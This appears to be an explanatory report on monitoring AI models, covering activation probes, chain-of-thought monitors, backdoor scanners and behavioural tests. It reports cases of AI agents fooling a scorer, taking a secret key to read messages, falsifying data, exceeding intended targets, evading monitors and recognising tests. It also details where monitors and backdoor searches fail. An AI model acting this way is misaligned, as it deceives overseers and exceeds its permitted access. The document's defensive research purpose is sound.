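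The records of this change could be complete and accurate. The code repository has the engineer's name and the reviewer's approval, the scheduler links the job to an account, and the training dashboard shows the average reward rising as intended. An insider who wanted to damage the model could propose the same line of code with the same explanation, and nobody could tell from these records whether the change was malicious.

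Investigators could still use the commit to find out when the reward changed and compare the model's behaviour before and after, but only after somebody had noticed the broken code. Without the commit, they would have to search the whole training run.

### Goals and capabilities nobody chose

When a model develops a goal or capability that its developers did not intend, there may be no particular act to record, such as a login, commit or file write. Training strengthens whatever behaviour lowers the loss or raises the reward, and the same GPU kernels run whether the model is learning to fix software or to exploit flaws in it.

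In July, for example, the OpenAI agents tried to fool a scorer. Nobody had written that aim into the code, and only the agents' written reasoning revealed it.

Developers can test checkpoints at intervals and keep the results. If a model fails a hacking test at step 40,000 and passes it at step 50,000, the team knows roughly when the ability appeared, though not which data or updates produced it. If nobody thought to test for an ability, the training records will look the same before and after it appears.

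## Monitors that read the model's reasoning and activations

Ordinary telemetry does not record when a model acquires a harmful ability or follows a backdoor, so developers have to gather that evidence separately. They can examine the model's activations, written reasoning, weights or behaviour in tests.

### Why nobody logs every activation

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token at two bytes each. Counting only these outputs, every token produces

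80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

of activations. A service that generates a million tokens a second would have to save 1.3 TB a second, or about 113 petabytes a day. Moving that much data would fill 26 of the 400 Gbit/s links described earlier. The text of the same replies comes to about 4 MB a second.

Stored activations would also be hard to search, because each of the 8,192 numbers rarely has a meaning on its own that an analyst could put in a rule. Developers therefore read activations while they are still in GPU memory and keep only a result.

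### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. The simplest kind raises an event when

w·h + b > τ

where h is the activation vector from one layer, w a list of learned weights of the same length, b a constant and τ the threshold. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results. For an imaginary layer of three numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5, 2), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −2 give a score of 1.5. The probe would raise an event with a threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 2.

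To train a probe, developers run labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model and collect the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones score low. Afterwards, they choose the threshold using different examples.

The probe runs next to the model, usually on the same machine, and reuses numbers that the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per layer. It needs

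2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe can take more resources than running it. With the 80-layer model above, the activations for a one-million-token prompt take up 16 GB for a single layer and 1.3 TB for all 80.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results informed probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt.

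| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Flags harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

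Neither probe was trained on long prompts. The linear probe missed almost every attack in them because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window, so even a short harmful passage can produce a high score.

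Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they contain many more harmless passages that could score high by accident. A related probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also helps, but it cost the researchers 22 times as much.

If a million ordinary short prompts include 100 attacks, the selected probe flags about 7,000 harmless prompts and 91 attacks, so only 1.3% of its alarms are real. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe's result in clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty is large.

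The paper's main results table doesn't support its claim that one of its probes outperforms all the language models tested. That probe has a weighted average error rate of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the weights from an earlier version of the study, which penalised missed attacks less, the selected probe comes out ahead, with 0.88% against 1.32%. The comparison therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters relative to a false alarm. The paper doesn't include error rates from live Gemini traffic.

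### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the exchange, including while Claude is writing its reply. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a modified version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

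0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with an innocent question. Training therefore focuses on the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag innocent openings. Training also averages scores over 16 tokens, because a single odd token could otherwise flag the whole exchange.

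Anthropic tried the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without blocking any. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would have about 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 flags daily.

The 0.05% includes both correct and false flags, so it is a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate, given that nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless. Anthropic's 2025 system refused 0.38% of traffic, but Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.036% for an intermediate version without a probe. The probe's main advantage therefore seems to be that it saves computing power. The final system needed about an eighth as much as the intermediate version, and it was harder to get past in human tests.

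Errors overlapped less between the probe and the separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, so the probe is useful as a second signal. But when used alone, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Probes for hidden behaviour

Probes can also look for signs that a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave badly after a trigger. Linear probes recognised when these models were about to do so with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

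This is encouraging evidence that a probe can sometimes find a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. But the researchers built the backdoors themselves, and one that somebody else planted might look different inside the model. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms the probe would raise at a particular threshold.

Each probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. OpenAI uses activation classifiers for some higher-risk cases and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), trains and tunes them separately for each model. If the activations suggest a harmful reply is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user until a second check finishes.

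### Monitors that read the written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra also reads the user's requests, the agent's commands and their results. It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files or transferring sensitive data without permission. OpenAI thinks this kind of monitor would have paged its staff before the July breach.

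A language-model monitor needs fewer labelled examples than a probe because developers can describe unwanted behaviour to it in words. It can also explain its alerts in words, while a probe only outputs a score. But the monitor has to read everything the agent reads and writes, which OpenAI acknowledges takes significant compute.

Inside OpenAI, the monitor gives each issue a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest priority. For customers, the monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful command may finish before the monitor reacts. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security systems through webhooks, which are automatic messages to an address the customer chooses.

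Coverage depends on how the customer connects to Astra. The monitor doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions API, where the model can't combine reasoning with tools. Some requests through the Responses API have no persistent conversation ID, so the monitor checks them and can send alerts, but it can't link them into one history or pause the conversation. For customers with zero retention, a detailed explanation may not be available.

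Customers who want to run their own monitor often can't get the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared providers' documentation in May 2026. OpenAI supplied only summaries. Anthropic could return full or summarized reasoning, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. A customer's SIEM may therefore receive an agent's commands with little or no explanation of why the agent ran them.

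### What the reasoning leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and measured how often their written reasoning omitted what influenced the answer. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer did not, so a monitor needs to read the reasoning as well as the answer. But in 11.8% of all cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, and a monitor that relies on the model's admissions would miss these cases.

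The newest evidence is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), which states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

OpenAI tested one monitor that read only the model's reasoning, one that read only its actions and answers, and one that read both. The two that read reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, while the one that read only actions and answers did better. Reading the reasoning worked less well mostly because Astra wrote less of it, and sometimes none. When Astra wrote as much reasoning as Sol, most of the gap closed.

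Two gaps remained even then, one in a test involving destructive actions and the other in a test where the researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. In both tests, the researchers' change affected Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra then solves half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer customers a mode without reasoning, but the result suggests that Astra needs to write down less of its work than Sol does.

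A model's written reasoning can also have nothing to do with its answer. When told to think about anything except the history question it had been given, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. Recalling a fact probably takes little written reasoning, so this example doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a long calculation. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in unrelated text, although Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

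OpenAI stresses that these problems appeared largely in tests that encouraged Astra to avoid detection. It also reports that Astra respected security limits more often than Sol did in its alignment tests. This supports some confidence in Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't make the monitor more reliable. OpenAI says that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

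Future designs could leave monitors even less to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the method until none of a model's reasoning was readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that the new design didn't cause Astra's greater control over what it writes, but is still investigating the cause.

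### Searching a model for backdoors

Developers can also search a model for backdoors before they deploy it. Some methods study how a known backdoor works, while others try to find an unknown trigger.

One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used it on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but turning these features off often failed to stop the language switch. Features from the main stream of information between layers controlled the switch better.

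A security team could use such a feature as an alarm even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. But the researchers had examples with the trigger from the start, and a team that doesn't know the trigger can't choose the feature this way.

The backdoor may not have separate machinery to look for either. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied similar backdoors in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information from one token to another. For each model, they compared the ten heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language, using

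J = shared heads / distinct heads in both lists

The overlap values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six of the ten heads were the same. The triggers largely reused parts the model needs for ordinary work, so a search for unusual extra parts might miss them. Lasnier and colleagues hope defenders can use this overlap, but they studied only language switching.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to find a trigger that the defender doesn't know. It works in three steps, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes:

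1. It prompts the model to reproduce poisoned training examples it may have memorised.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It tests these as possible triggers and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and attention.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 23% by the 3/n rule. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters. The method assumes that the model has memorised some of the poisoned training data and that the trigger is a fixed string, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context.

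The first assumption doesn't always hold. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one text was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner, and used only one backdoor, so the result doesn't show how common this weakness is.

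*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method for finding backdoor triggers from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. It calculates a statistic from the weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method needs no examples and no prior suspicion, which makes it attractive for routine checks. However, an attacker who knows about it can defeat it, and its performance on large models is unknown.

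Searches for backdoors are most useful when a new checkpoint enters the model registry, because a developer can run them once per file instead of on every request. A positive result gives investigators a specific trigger to test, but a negative result is much weaker evidence because each method finds only certain kinds of backdoor.

### What behavioural tests can miss

A behavioural test runs the model on chosen inputs and checks what it does. A change in the results between checkpoints can raise an alert. These tests work well for reasonably common behaviour, but they cover only a sample of possible inputs.

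OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. For each task, OpenAI had Astra produce the next turn of the earlier conversation and used a language model to simulate the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. The flagged cases included Astra taking a secret key from a running service and using it to read messages.

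How many runs the test includes can determine whether it finds anything. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 100 runs, the chance of seeing no falsification would have been

(1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%

Secret triggers are much harder to find by sampling. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 54,218 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none. The developer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. An attacker can also choose a string that never occurs in ordinary text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

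Small differences in the wording of a test can also change its results. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the intended targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. A developer who had tested only the second wording would have thought the behaviour very rare.

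Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Apollo found higher rates of awareness, up to 50.6%, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

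### Fitting the monitors into a SIEM

The four approaches differ in how much they cover and how easily their results fit into a SIEM.

| | Coverage | Cost | Labelled examples | Fit with a SIEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Every token, but only for behaviour similar to the training examples | Very low per token | Many, plus new training for each model | Good: a score and an event for each request |
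| Chain-of-thought monitors | A wide range of behaviour, if the reasoning or actions reveal it | High: another model reads each conversation | Few to start, more to measure errors | Good: an alert with a priority and usually an explanation |
| Interpretability and backdoor searches | One checkpoint at a time, for certain kinds of backdoor | Varies, but paid once per checkpoint | Triggered prompts for feature studies, none for some scanners | Fair: a scan result linked to a file |
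| Behavioural tests | Only the inputs tested | Rises with the number of runs | A way to judge each result | Fair: a pass rate for each checkpoint |

A probe's event can look much like any other security event. This one has invented values:

```
{ "time": "2026-10-06T14:22:09Z", "monitor": "cyber-probe-7",
  "model": "sha256 7be1...", "account": "acme-travel", "trace": "7c41",
  "token": 412, "score": 3.1, "threshold": 2.5, "action": "escalated" }
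```

The account and trace number let an analyst find the customer's other requests and any tool calls. The analyst still has to check the score against the text, if the provider has kept it.

The model's hash and the probe's version also matter. If alerts double overnight, the cause may be an attack or a new checkpoint whose activations no longer suit the old probe. Without these two fields, the team could spend hours investigating customers who had done nothing unusual.

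An intruder with control of the serving machine could switch the probe off or change its threshold. The operator can check for this by sending a known harmful test prompt at fixed intervals and raising an alarm if no event arrives. Operators use the same precaution for quiet event logs, and it also catches a probe that has stopped working by accident.
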